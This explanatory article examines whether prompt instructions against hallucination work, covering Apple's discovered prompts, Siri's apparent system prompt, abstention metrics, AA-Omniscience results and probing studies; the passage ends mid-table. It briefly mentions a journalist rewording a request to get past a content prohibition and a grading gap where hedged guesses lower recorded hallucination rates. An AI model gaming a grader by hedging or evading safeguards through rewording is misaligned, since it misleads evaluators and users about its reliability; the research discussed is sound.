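# Whether telling a language model not to hallucinate works, and what it costs in coverage

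## What does it mean to tell a language model not to hallucinate?

A large language model is a program that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. The model computes a probability for each token that could come next given the text so far, selects one, appends it, and repeats this until the reply ends. These models sometimes write fluent but false statements, called hallucinations. A simple way to try to prevent them is to add a line to the prompt such as "do not hallucinate" or "say so if you do not know".

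Telling a language model not to hallucinate seems odd given how it generates text, because no step checks a statement against the world. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, describes accuracy as something of a by-product. Training makes a model good at producing probable continuations, which are often, but not always, true. The model also picks tokens partly by chance. Developers can raise a setting called temperature, which makes the model choose less likely tokens more often. This can make the output more creative, but it also raises the risk of hallucination.

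The line telling a model not to hallucinate often goes in the system prompt, the text that a developer places before the conversation to govern how the model behaves. *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), an Apple talk for app developers, calls this text "instructions" and explains that the model receives it before any other prompt. Apple trained its model to obey instructions over whatever the user types. In the talk's demonstration, with an instruction to write scary stories for teenagers in place, the model wrote a scary bedtime story about a fox and later a scary poem about bagels. An instruction can evidently change the tone of everything that follows, and a model can apply a scary tone to any subject because tone depends only on the words. It is much less obvious that an instruction can make a model's answers true, since that depends on something outside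 the words.

### What counts as a hallucination

Researchers first used "hallucination" for output not grounded in the input, such as a summary detail that doesn't appear in the article. They later used it for false output in general, a shift that *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces. Some people use it for any mistake. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, has seconded Mike Caulfield's complaint that this habit has made the word nearly worthless.

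A narrower, usable definition of hallucination is fluent output that is false or that the material given to the model does not support. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, add the detail that matters most for prompts, which is that the model makes a plausible but wrong statement when it could have admitted uncertainty.

The two halves of the definition require different checks. Factuality is agreement with the world. In Cossio's example, a model fails on factuality by naming Charles Lindbergh as the first person to walk on the moon, which a reader can check in any encyclopedia. Faithfulness is agreement with the source that the user or developer supplied. If an article reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and the model writes in its summary that the agency rejected it, the summary is unfaithful, and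 a reader needs only the article to catch the error.

Output can pass one check and fail the other. In a variant of the same example, the summary says that China has started testing a COVID-19 vaccine. This is true, since China did so in 2020, but nothing in the article supports it. A summary that is faithful to a mistaken article repeats the mistake. An instruction to keep to the article is meant to prevent unsupported claims like the one about the vaccine, but it doesn't correct errors in the article itself.

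*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, also divides hallucinations this way, but papers don't use the labels consistently. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark whose context is only a role and a question, counts an answer as unfaithful if it misinterprets the question. Its faithfulness scores therefore measure something different from those of a summarization test.

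Fabrication is the narrower fault of inventing a specific thing, such as a citation, a credential or a quotation. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes it from factual contradiction, which includes getting the relation between two real things wrong. The Lindbergh example is a factual contradiction because the model wrongly connects him with the moon, and both are real. In another of Cossio's examples, the model invents a "Parisian Tiger", supposedly extinct since 1885. Fabrications are especially harmful in law and medicine, where models have produced nonexistent court cases and research citations that look real until somebody tries to find them.

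Instead of hallucinating, the model could abstain by declining to answer or saying that the answer is unknown or absent from the source. Apple gave Siri an instruction of this sort in 2026. According to KNTS, in *Apple is making Siri AI say no more clearly*, the second test version of iOS 27 directs Siri to say that it cannot access web pages when a user pastes a link and asks for a summary. Siri could not read the page before the change either, so the instruction only makes it say so.

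No model can always follow the instruction "do not hallucinate" if it is taken literally. Cossio sets out a proof from an earlier paper, *Hallucination is Inevitable*. The proof treats the model as a computable function h, which training takes through a series of states h[0], h[1], h[2], and so on. It treats the truth as another computable function f, which gives the one correct output f(s) for every input s. The model hallucinates if, in every state, its output differs from f(s) on at least one input s. If the inputs are listed as s0, s1, s2, ..., f can be defined so that f(s0) differs from h[0](s0), f(s1) differs from h[1](s1), and so on down the diagonal. Every state then gives a wrong output on at least one input, so the model hallucinates.

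The proof constructs its "truth" to contradict the model, so it doesn't show how often a real model errs on real questions, or whether a line in the prompt lowers that rate. It also treats f(s) as the only right output, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination whenever an answer exists, even though people who add the line to a prompt usually want the model to say that.

### Apple's two sentences

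The instruction became famous in August 2024. Apple had released the first developer beta of macOS 15.1, with early versions of its Apple Intelligence features for handling text and images, on July 29, according to AppleInsider's *Discovered Apple Intelligence prompts show Apple's attempt at preventing AI disaster*. A Reddit user, devanxd2000, found a folder of what looked like plain-English system prompts in the system files. Willison (2024), in *macOS 15.1 Beta 1*, reproduced one for a tool that drafts email replies. The prompt gives the model the role of a mail assistant, specifies a concise and natural reply of at most 50 words, and ends with "Do not hallucinate. Do not make up factual information."

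Besides those two sentences, MacRumors' *Apple's Hidden AI Prompts Discovered in macOS Beta* (2024) printed the prompt for a related step, in which the model identifies the questions in an incoming email and suggests short answers for the user to choose from. The prompt's stated reason is that the user's choice "will help reduce hallucination in drafting the response". The mail assistant then uses the questions and answers to write a draft. If a friend asks which day suits for dinner, the user supplies the day, and the remaining risk is that the model adds a detail neither person supplied, such as a restaurant. In this setting, the instruction mostly concerns faithfulness to a supplied text, even though the phrase "factual information" suggests factuality.

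Much of the reaction mocked the two sentences on their own. "Apple cracked the AI code", wrote one MacRumors reader, and another professed not to have realized it was that easy. Willison was amused by how politely Apple had phrased the request. Quartz's *Apple's AI is a far cry from Tim Cook's goal* took the wording as a sign of weak protection and gave an example involving another instruction. Apple's prompt for turning a user's photos into video stories forbids anything sad. Wes Davis of The Verge could not get "images of sadness" from the feature, but he did get a video of people in mourning, which included a dead grasshopper. Rewording the request got around the prohibition once, but that doesn't show how often the prohibition holds, and avoiding a sad tone is a different task from avoiding invented information.

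One MacRumors reader had the more serious objection that the line would fail because the AI "does not know if it's hallucinating or not". heise online's *AI*, a German news report, found similar doubts among experts and a comparison with another instruction in some of the Apple prompts, which demands output in valid JSON, a strict data format. Commentators also doubted that the model would always produce valid JSON, but software can check the output and try again until it is valid. An invented restaurant would pass that check, because the check tests only the format.

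Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence-Related Instructions* pointed out that it was unclear whether the files held the live instructions or something left over from development. That doubt has since weakened a little. Before Apple announced the project, AppleInsider obtained summarization prompts from people familiar with it, and later found the same prompts in the beta. Apple's 2025 talk also confirms that Apple Intelligence instructs its model through prompts. Neither fact proves that the mail prompt ran in this exact form.

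One of the writers whose reactions Tsai collected in *Apple's Hidden AI Prompts* granted that telling a model not to hallucinate would not stop hallucination, but thought the instruction worth including if it improved a meaningful percentage of results on average. In *Is telling a model to "not hallucinate" absurd?*, the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (posting as yoavg, 2024) argued that the instruction is not absurd, since a model may have internal signs of when it is improvising. Much of the mockery assumed that the instruction was worthless unless it worked every time. Improving results on average is a lower standard, and an experiment can test whether the instruction meets it.

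Apple has kept recommending blunt commands. In a 2025 talk, it suggests an all-caps "DO NOT" to stop unwanted output. In the same talk, it warns against relying on the model for facts, because the model is compact enough to run on the phone, and its output about bagels included a plain bagel with many toppings. Apple's 2026 developer guide, *Prompting an on-device foundation model*, still proposes words like "must" and "do not" for emphasis, but it also advises developers to write something as short as "Answer this question" and evaluate the results, "instead of trying to enforce accuracy".

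### The kinds of instruction

An anti-fabrication instruction is any wording in a prompt meant to stop the model from making things up. These instructions differ in what they tell the model to do when it lacks a fact.

| Kind | Sample wording | What the model can do when a fact is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Bare prohibition | "Do not hallucinate." | The wording leaves this open |
| Permission to abstain | "If you do not know, say 'I don't know'." | Admit it |
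| Restriction to a source | "Use only the attached report." | Leave the fact out, or report that the source lacks it |
| Demand for quotations or citations | "After each claim, quote the sentence that supports it." | Drop any claim that has no quotation |
| Stated penalty | "A wrong answer costs two points; 'I don't know' costs nothing." | Weigh a guess against the price of an error |

Real prompts are messier than the table. The apparent system prompt of Siri AI, the assistant in the iOS 27 beta, contains nearly every kind of instruction listed there. The developer julianschiavo posted it online in 2026. Apple did not publish it, but Cassinelli, in *Read The Siri AI System Prompt For Yourself*, quotes the same opening and puts the full prompt at over 30 printed pages.

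Prohibitions often list what the model must not fabricate. Penn (2026), in *How to Fix Your AI Prompts*, quotes and objects to a LinkedIn post that recommends "Never fabricate" followed by statistics, articles, people and URLs. The Siri prompt's "Never fabricate or guess flight numbers" is not a bare prohibition, because the prompt also tells the model to look in the user's messages and mail, or to search for flights by airline and route.

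Permission to abstain easily becomes a requirement. Siri's data comes in records with named fields, and the instruction for a missing field is "Tell the user what information is missing". This rule leaves the model less to judge than a permission does, because the model can check the record for a missing field instead of deciding whether it knows enough.

Prompts vary in how strictly they limit a model to a source. The Siri prompt requires every cited fact to come from a retrieved record. For financial, legal and medical questions, it also bars the model from answering from its own knowledge, even when the fact is well known. This rule blocks correct answers from memory as well as invented ones.

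A model told to cite its sources can fabricate the citations. Apple evidently foresaw this and requires Siri to cite a source for every claim it takes from a search, copying each identifier verbatim from the results.

Some prompts express the penalty for a wrong answer in points, while others use alarming language. The points in the table specify how much worse a wrong answer is than an admission of ignorance. The Siri prompt describes inferring a missing value as "a CATASTROPHIC violation of trust", which conveys urgency but not how the two compare. It also puts this warning right beside the instruction to tell the user what is missing. If Siri invents fewer values as a result, an outside observer can't tell which of the two sentences was responsible, so tests of different wordings have to change one thing at a time.

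Another line in the Siri prompt applies to all of these kinds: "If a claim can't be grounded, leave it out." A model can comply by dropping claims it would have invented, but also by dropping true and useful ones that it fails to connect to a source. A reader who sees only the finished answer will not notice these omissions, and some scoring methods also fail to detect them. *HalluScore* labels a cautious answer "no hallucination", so a model that answered every question cautiously would have no recorded hallucinations, even though it might have told its users very little. Anyone who adds such a line to a prompt therefore needs to check both whether it reduces fabrication and what else it removes from the answers.

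## How can fewer fabrications be told apart from fewer answers?

Short factual questions are the easiest way to measure whether an instruction removes mostly fabrications or many true statements as well. Each question has one correct answer, so each reply is correct, wrong or an abstention. Longer texts need to be scored claim by claim, which a later section covers.

Even researchers who sort replies into only three kinds divide the counts by different totals, and that choice can make the same instruction look excellent or mediocre.

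### One hundred questions

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. A developer then adds "say so if you do not know" to the prompt and asks the same questions. This time the model gets 55 right, gets 15 wrong, and abstains on 30.

The simplest explanation is that 25 wrong answers and 5 right ones became abstentions. The totals don't prove this, because the model might also have corrected some wrong answers and changed some right ones to wrong. An experimenter has to compare the two runs question by question to find out. The rest of the example assumes the simple explanation.

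Precision is the share of the model's answers that are correct. It rises from 60% (60 of 100 answers) to 79% (55 of 70).

Coverage is the share of the available correct answers that the model gives. The available answers here are the 60 that the model got right without the instruction, since an instruction can't supply facts the model never learned. With the instruction, it still gets 55 of them right, so coverage is 92%. The other 5 (8%) are over-abstentions. Some papers use "coverage" for the share of questions that the model attempts, which this example calls the attempt rate. The attempt rate falls to 70%, which overstates the loss of correct answers because most of the abstentions replaced wrong ones.

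"Hallucination rate" has at least three versions for short questions. All of them count wrong answers, but they divide by different things:

| Measure | Calculation | Before | With the instruction | With 30 random abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct / all questions | 60% | 55% | 42% |
| Precision | Correct / answers given | 60% | 79% | 60% |
| Attempt rate | Answers given / all questions | 100% | 70% | 70% |
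| Coverage | Correct / questions right before | 100% | 92% | 70% |
| Over-abstention | Right answers lost / questions right before | 0% | 8% | 30% |
| Hallucination rate, per question | Wrong / all questions | 40% | 15% | 28% |
| Hallucination rate, per answer | Wrong / answers given | 40% | 21% | 40% |
| Hallucination rate, per miss | Wrong / (wrong + abstentions) | 100% | 33% | 48% |

The instruction improves precision and all three hallucination rates, but it worsens accuracy, the attempt rate, coverage and over-abstention. Someone promoting the instruction could truthfully report that the hallucination rate fell by 25, 19 or 67 percentage points, depending on which rate they chose.

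The rate per miss is the least intuitive. It measures how often the model gives a wrong answer, instead of abstaining, on the questions it doesn't get right. A model that never abstains therefore has a rate of 100%, even if it gets 99 of 100 questions right.

The last column of the table shows the average result if the model abstained on 30 questions picked at random. It would lose 18 right answers and 12 wrong ones. Its hallucination rate per question would fall from 40% to 28%, and its rate per miss would fall by half, but the answers it still gave would be no more reliable than before, as its unchanged precision of 60% shows.

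But a model can also raise its precision by answering very few questions. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, compared ways of making small open models abstain on trivia questions. One of them, self-consistency, has the model answer a question several times and abstain if the answers disagree. With Qwen2.5-3B, this cut wrong answers from 40.5% of all questions to 1.7% and raised precision from 58% to 90%. It also cut correct answers from 55.5% to 14.8%, because the model now abstained on most of the questions it had been getting right.

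The clearest way to report an instruction's effect is to count the right and wrong answers to the same 100 questions with and without it. Readers can then judge whether avoiding some wrong answers is worth losing some right ones. Suppose a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses k points. The model scores 60 − 40k without the instruction (60 right, 40 wrong) and 55 − 15k with it (55 right, 15 wrong), so the instruction helps whenever k is more than 0.2. In a quiz with no penalty for wrong answers, it lowers the score by five points. For questions about drug doses, where a wrong answer could do much more harm than a right one does good, the instruction is clearly worth using.

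### A higher threshold or better discrimination

A model's answer threshold is the confidence level above which it answers instead of abstaining. If an instruction raises the threshold, the model stops giving its least confident answers. Most of these may be wrong, but some will be right, so precision rises and coverage falls.

An instruction might instead improve discrimination, meaning how well the model separates the questions it can answer from those it can't. With the same 30 abstentions, the model might then get 58 right and 12 wrong instead of 55 and 15. Precision would rise from 79% to 83%, and coverage from 92% to 97%.

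One way to tell these effects apart is to rank the model's original 100 answers from most to least confident, then calculate the error rate among the top 40, the top 70 and all 100. The table below shows this for two imaginary models that each know the answers to the same 60 questions. Model A's top 40 answers include 4 errors and its top 70 include 15. Model B discriminates better between right and wrong answers, so its top 40 include 1 error and its top 70 include 12.

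| Answers given | Error rate, random ranking | Error rate, model A | Error rate, model B | Error rate, perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40% | 10% | 2.5% | 0% |
| 70 | 40% | 21% | 17% | 14% |
| 100 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Plotting the error rate against the number of answers gives a curve for each model. Raising the threshold moves a model along its curve, towards fewer answers and fewer errors. Better discrimination lowers the curve. The curves meet at 100 answers, where the model never abstains and the ranking makes no difference. Even a perfect ranking leaves errors at 70 answers, because the model knows only 60.

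Testing one instruction gives one point, which has to be compared with the curve for the same model without the instruction. In the 100-question example, the instruction led to 70 answers with a 21% error rate. If the original model was model A, that point is on its curve, and a higher threshold is enough to explain the result. A result of 58 right and 12 wrong would be below the curve, which would suggest better discrimination.

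Drawing the curve requires a confidence score for each original answer. The score can come from the probabilities the model gave to its tokens, or from how often the model repeats the answer when asked again. A poor confidence score makes the original curve look worse than it should, so an instruction that only raised the threshold for answering could appear to have improved discrimination.

Sometimes two results are enough without the full curve. Raising a threshold can only remove answers and lowering it can only add them, so a threshold change can't produce more right answers and fewer wrong ones at the same time. Altinisik and colleagues found such a case when they compared training methods on Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model. Before any of the changes, it got 77.0% of the trivia questions right and 22.0% wrong. Their results included:

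| Method | Right | Wrong | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge probing | 64.3% | 6.9% | 90.3% | 82.8% |
| Self-consistency | 74.0% | 11.3% | 86.7% | 94.3% |
| VeriFY, simplest version | 70.5% | 6.6% | 91.5% | 89.8% |

Knowledge probing trains the model to abstain on questions it previously got wrong. Altinisik and colleagues' VeriFY trains it to test its first answer with a related question before deciding whether to abstain. VeriFY gave about 6 more right answers per 100 questions than knowledge probing, and slightly fewer wrong ones. It must therefore have made the model better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones than knowledge probing did, or left it knowing more.

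The comparison with self-consistency is less clear. VeriFY had fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, which could just mean it abstains more readily. Deciding between the two methods would require a curve for at least one of them.

### Hallucination F1

People comparing many methods often want one number to rank them by. Altinisik and colleagues propose Hallucination F1, the harmonic mean of precision and coverage. It is low if either precision or coverage is low, so a model can't score well by answering almost nothing or by answering everything badly.

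If C is the number of correct answers, W the number of wrong ones and O the number of over-abstentions, then

F1 = 2C / (2C + W + O).

An over-abstention is a question that the original model got right and the changed model declines to answer. In the 100-question example, the model given the instruction has a Hallucination F1 of 110 / (110 + 15 + 5), or 85%. The original model scores 75%, and a model that abstains at random scores 65%. Hallucination F1 therefore distinguishes a useful instruction from indiscriminate abstention.

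Its weakness is that the formula weights W and O equally, so a fabricated answer counts the same as an unnecessary "I don't know". On Gemma-2-9B, self-consistency scores 90.4% and the simplest version of VeriFY scores 90.6%, but self-consistency gives 11.3 wrong answers per 100 questions and VeriFY gives 6.6. That difference matters to someone who has to deal with the consequences of wrong answers.

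The equal weighting can even give an unchanged model a higher score than a method that reduces wrong answers. Knowledge probing scores 86.4% on the same model. Altinisik and colleagues don't give a score for the unchanged model, but by their formula it would score about 87%, because it almost never abstains. Yet it gives more than three times as many wrong answers as knowledge probing.

Coverage also depends on which questions the original model answered correctly. If one of those answers was correct by luck and the changed model responds "I don't know" instead, the formula counts the response as an over-abstention. Because each model has its own set of originally correct answers, Hallucination F1 can compare methods applied to one model but can't show which of two models is more reliable. A model that originally gave very few correct answers can score well by continuing to give them.

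### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes hallucination rates for leading models from a test called AA-Omniscience. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The questions have short, exact answers that only an expert would be likely to know. Models have to answer from memory, without web search or other tools.

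The system prompt asks for just the answer, but it also tells the model to be clear if it doesn't know or needs more information, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". The test's hallucination rates therefore show how readily models guess despite an anti-fabrication instruction. Since every model is tested with this instruction, the results don't show how much it helps, or how many abstentions are on questions the model would otherwise have answered correctly.

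Another language model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question about the heat content of coal coke, the right answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. An answer of 25 is partially correct because it isn't precise enough, while 28.0 is incorrect. Under the grader's instructions, a reply that admits ignorance but then suggests two possible names counts as not attempted. A model could therefore lower its hallucination rate by hedging its guesses.

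The published hallucination rate is the rate per miss from the 100-question example, with partially correct answers added to the denominator:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

Artificial Analysis also reports accuracy and a net score, which is the percentage of all questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. This corresponds to a wrong-answer penalty of k = 1 in the earlier calculation. A model that refused every question would score zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested, because only three scored above zero.

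In October 2026, the firm introduced a harder version with 3,000 questions. On this version, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a hallucination rate of 59% (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026), and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has a rate of 50% (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have much lower rates, at 11% and 4% respectively (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*).

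It would be easy to read the first figure as meaning that GPT-6.2 Astra makes things up in 59% of its answers. Finding the real share of wrong answers requires the model's accuracy. For Carbon and Opus 5.5, this follows from their net scores of 54 and 48. If c is the percentage correct, n the net score and h the hallucination rate as a fraction, the percentage wrong is h(100 − c). The net score is therefore n = c − h(100 − c), which rearranges to

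c = (n + 100h) / (1 + h).

For Carbon, this gives (54 + 11) / 1.11, or about 59% correct. For Opus 5.5, it gives (48 + 50) / 1.5, or about 65%.

Only limits can be calculated for the other two models. Argon's net score isn't among the top three, the lowest of which is 46, so its accuracy must be below 49%. Artificial Analysis ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2, so Astra's accuracy should be above the 68% that the older Claude Fable 5.1 achieved. That should leave at most 32% of the questions, and 59% of those is at most 19% of all questions.

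| Model | Published hallucination rate | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Abstained or partially correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | At least 68% | At most 19% | At most 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | About 65% | About 17% | About 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | About 59% | About 5% | About 37% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | Below 49% | 2% to 4% | At least 49% |

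These error rates apply to unusually hard questions and would probably be lower for everyday ones. Still, the table makes the choice between models clearer than the published rates do. For every 100 questions, Opus 5.5 gives about 7 more right answers than Carbon and about 13 more wrong ones. Carbon is the better choice if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about half the benefit of a right one. Argon is wrong least often, but it leaves around half the questions or more without a full answer.

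The table can't show whether Carbon has better discrimination than Opus 5.5 or just a higher threshold for answering, because the models differ in knowledge and the table has only one data point for each. Carbon's answers are more reliable, with about 93% precision against 79% for Opus 5.5 if partially correct answers are left out. But Opus 5.5 might match that precision if it abstained as often.

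A low hallucination rate doesn't guarantee that a model's answers are more trustworthy. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26% and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had 81%. Haiku got 16% of the questions right, which means it got about 22% wrong. GPT-5 got 39% right and about 49% wrong. When either model gave an answer, it was right a little over 40% of the time. Haiku's rate was much lower because it abstained more. The lowest rate on the original test in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* is 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that ranks far from the top for accuracy.

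The firm also uses these results in its Intelligence Index, an overall ranking of models. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy makes up 10% of the index, and 100% minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. Under these weights, the original model in the 100-question example would get 6.0 index points, and the instruction would raise this to 8.8. Abstaining on 30 random questions instead would raise the score from 6.0 to 6.8, even though the model would give 18 fewer right answers and be wrong just as often when it answered. The same random abstentions would lower its net score from 20 to 14.

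## How can words in a prompt change what a model makes up?

Counting right and wrong answers can show that an instruction works, but not how. Yoav Goldberg, who defended the instruction "don't hallucinate" in 2024, at first thought it was silly. Goldberg then asked what a model needs to follow any instruction, and identified two requirements. First, something inside the model has to differ between when it hallucinates and when it doesn't, in a way that can affect what it writes. Second, the model has to connect the words of the instruction with that internal difference.

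Goldberg thinks it is easy to connect the words "don't hallucinate" to the model's internal signal, if that signal exists. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of the behavior they want. In preference fine-tuning, each example pairs a preferred reply with a rejected reply to the same prompt. Suppose many of the prompts contain "don't hallucinate", and the preferred reply admits ignorance while the rejected one invents an answer. Training then rewards the model for using the signal whenever those words appear. Goldberg guessed that recent commercial models had already had this kind of training, because the term "hallucinate" had become so popular.

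Goldberg suggested that a model probably uses different mechanisms to recall a fact and to improvise an answer. An instruction not to hallucinate could work by making use of that difference. It might also make the model choose its most probable token more often. That would prevent some errors caused by random sampling, but only when the model already gives the right answer the highest probability.

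### Whether a text predictor can track truth

A commenter on the post, MostAwesomeDude, called the instruction absurd because a system that only manipulates symbols can't tell the real world from the others its text might describe. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) similarly argues that transformers, the design behind most language models, are "coherence engines" that must add another token at every step, and so can't suspend or decline an answer even when they have no facts to go on.

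The model has to keep writing, but it can write "I don't know." MostAwesomeDude's point is harder to dismiss, because a model answering from memory can't check its answer against the world. But a student in an exam can't either, and can often still tell a date they remember from one they are making up. Goldberg's argument requires only that a model can often tell what it remembers from what it is making up.

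Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, explained why learning to predict text might produce a stronger signal, one that tracks whether a statement is true. Text that says "The sun orbits the Earth" will often then call it an old misconception, while text that says the Earth orbits the sun is more likely to move on to the other planets. A model that predicts both continuations well needs some internal sign of which statement is true.

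Such a model could still write falsehoods, because it chooses each token before working out the rest of the sentence. Azaria and Mitchell had GPT-4 complete "Pluto is the smallest". The opening is plausible because Pluto used to be the smallest planet, but few true sentences begin that way. GPT-4 wrote that Pluto is the smallest dwarf planet in the solar system, when it is the second largest.

To look for the signal, Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They fed these to two small models and recorded the activations, which are the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. They then trained a separate small neural network to tell true statements from false ones using only the activations, and always tested it on a topic left out of its training. It was right 71% of the time for OPT-6.7b and 83%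 for Llama 2 7B, where guessing would give 50%. When they asked OPT-6.7b itself to judge the statements, with a few labeled examples to help, it was right only 54% of the time, so its answers barely reflected the information about truth in its activations.

### What a linear probe measures

Most later studies read the activations with a simpler tool, the linear probe. At each token, every layer of a model produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. In Azaria and Mitchell's two models, the list has 4,096 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant, and converts the sum into a probability:

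p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. To make p estimate the probability that a question is unanswerable, researchers fit w and b to questions with known labels, then test the probe on new questions. The weights define a direction in the space of possible hidden states, and p rises as the hidden state moves along it. Because the probe does so little computation, high accuracy on new questions suggests that the information was already easy to read in the model.

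The usual measure of a probe is its AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen unanswerable question higher than a randomly chosen answerable one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

A probe can be accurate even when the model's answers are useless. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), the small model Qwen3-0.6B answered yes on all 1,200 trials of a balanced yes-or-no test, so it scored 50%. A probe on its hidden states was right on 89.8% of the same trials.

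But a probe can also score high by picking up on the subject and wording of the questions. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, trained probes on SelfAware, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions, and got AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99. A classifier that saw only the words of each question, without a language model, reached 0.87, because the unanswerable questions differ from the answerable ones in subject and vocabulary. On CREPE, a set of real Reddit questions, some of which rest on a false assumption, the probes fell to between 0.69 and 0.73 and the word-only classifier to 0.59. So some of the internal signal is real, but it is much weaker than the SelfAware scores suggest.

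A model may also have several signals instead of one. According to *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), Orgad and colleagues found that probes trained to detect errors didn't transfer to all ten tasks. That paper leaves open whether a model represents a question nobody could answer the same way as one with missing information.

### A hint that changed the answers but not the probe

Even a real signal might not affect what the model writes. Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* by asking three older models questions about supplied passages, some of which didn't contain the answer. One prompt simply asked for an answer, while another also told the model what to reply if the question was unanswerable.

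They scored abstention with F1, the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of abstentions that were on unanswerable questions, and the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. They also trained linear probes to detect unanswerable questions, once with each prompt. These are the F1 scores for Flan-T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters:

| Question set | Replies, no hint | Replies, with hint | Probe, no hint | Probe, with hint |
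|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 37.3 | 91.5 | 89.9 | 89.4 |
| Natural Questions | 5.7 | 85.6 | 86.1 | 86.2 |
| MuSiQue | 8.2 | 74.7 | 77.5 | 77.3 |

On Natural Questions, the hint raised the score for the replies by 80 points and the score for the probe by 0.1. The model's hidden states already separated the two kinds of question without the hint, and with it the replies separated them about as well. The other models mostly showed the same pattern. The main exception was OPT-IML on MuSiQue, where the probe's score also rose, from 75.5 to 84.9.

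Slobodkin and colleagues tested whether the model was using the signal by erasing it. They altered the hidden states of another model, Flan-UL2, so that no linear probe could separate answerable from unanswerable questions. Its abstention F1 on SQuAD then fell from 50.1 to 31.2. The erasure also did a little other damage, reducing correct answers to answerable questions from 87.1% to 82.0%. But the drop in abstention was much larger, which suggests that the signal was influencing the replies.

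A prompt that only asks for an answer can reasonably imply that there is one. The hint removed that implication, so these gains don't mean that it made the models more truthful in general. The hint also lowered exact-match scores on answerable questions by an average of 7.1%.

### How fine-tuning can connect refusal to the signal

Goldberg's argument also requires that training connect a model's behavior to its internal signal. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence of such a connection in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Google released a base version, trained only to predict text, and a chat version, fine-tuned partly to decline questions it couldn't answer.

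Ferrando and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to split the base model's hidden states into many features. One feature was active mainly for names the model could recall facts about, such as LeBron James. Another was active for names it couldn't, such as a made-up basketball player called Wilson Brown. The same two features also distinguished known from unknown films, songs and cities.

They then changed the strength of these features in the chat model. When they turned up the unknown-name feature, the model refused almost every question, and in one example it refused a question about a famous player. When they turned up the known-name feature, it invented facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had otherwise declined to discuss. The features came from the base model, so fine-tuning had apparently connected refusal to an existing signal. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

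The connection may also exist in commercial models. The forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* says that Anthropic found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for known names suppress a default refusal. This supports Goldberg's claim about training, but none of these experiments changed the wording of an instruction.

### What a model registers and what it says

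Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, changed the instruction and measured the signal and the reply. They used 313 solvable mathematics problems, from high-school to Olympiad level, and 1,102 unsolvable variants that leave out essential information or contain a contradiction. One variant asks how many license plates have two different letters followed by two different digits, but also requires the two letters to be the same. Llama 3.1 8B worked through this step by step and answered 1,170.

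They trained two linear probes for each of seven open models. The knowledge probe predicts whether the problem is solvable, which tests whether the model represents that information internally. The verbalization probe predicts whether the model's response treats the problem as solvable. Another language model labeled the responses for the second probe, and its labels closely matched those of two human annotators on a sample of 100.

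On the license plate problem, the knowledge probe leaned towards "unsolvable", while the verbalization probe strongly indicated "solved". Across the seven models, AUROCs ranged from 0.66 to 0.87 for the knowledge probes and from 0.83 to 0.94 for the verbalization probes. The two probes used different directions in the hidden states. The cosine similarity between these directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.26 to 0.65.

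The experiment had four prompts, each more explicit than the last:

| Prompt | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Standard | Solve the problem step by step |
| Aware | Solve it, or state that it is unsolvable |
| Biased | The aware prompt, plus a statement that the problem is very likely unsolvable |
| Conditioned | The biased prompt, plus the likely reason: a contradiction or missing information |

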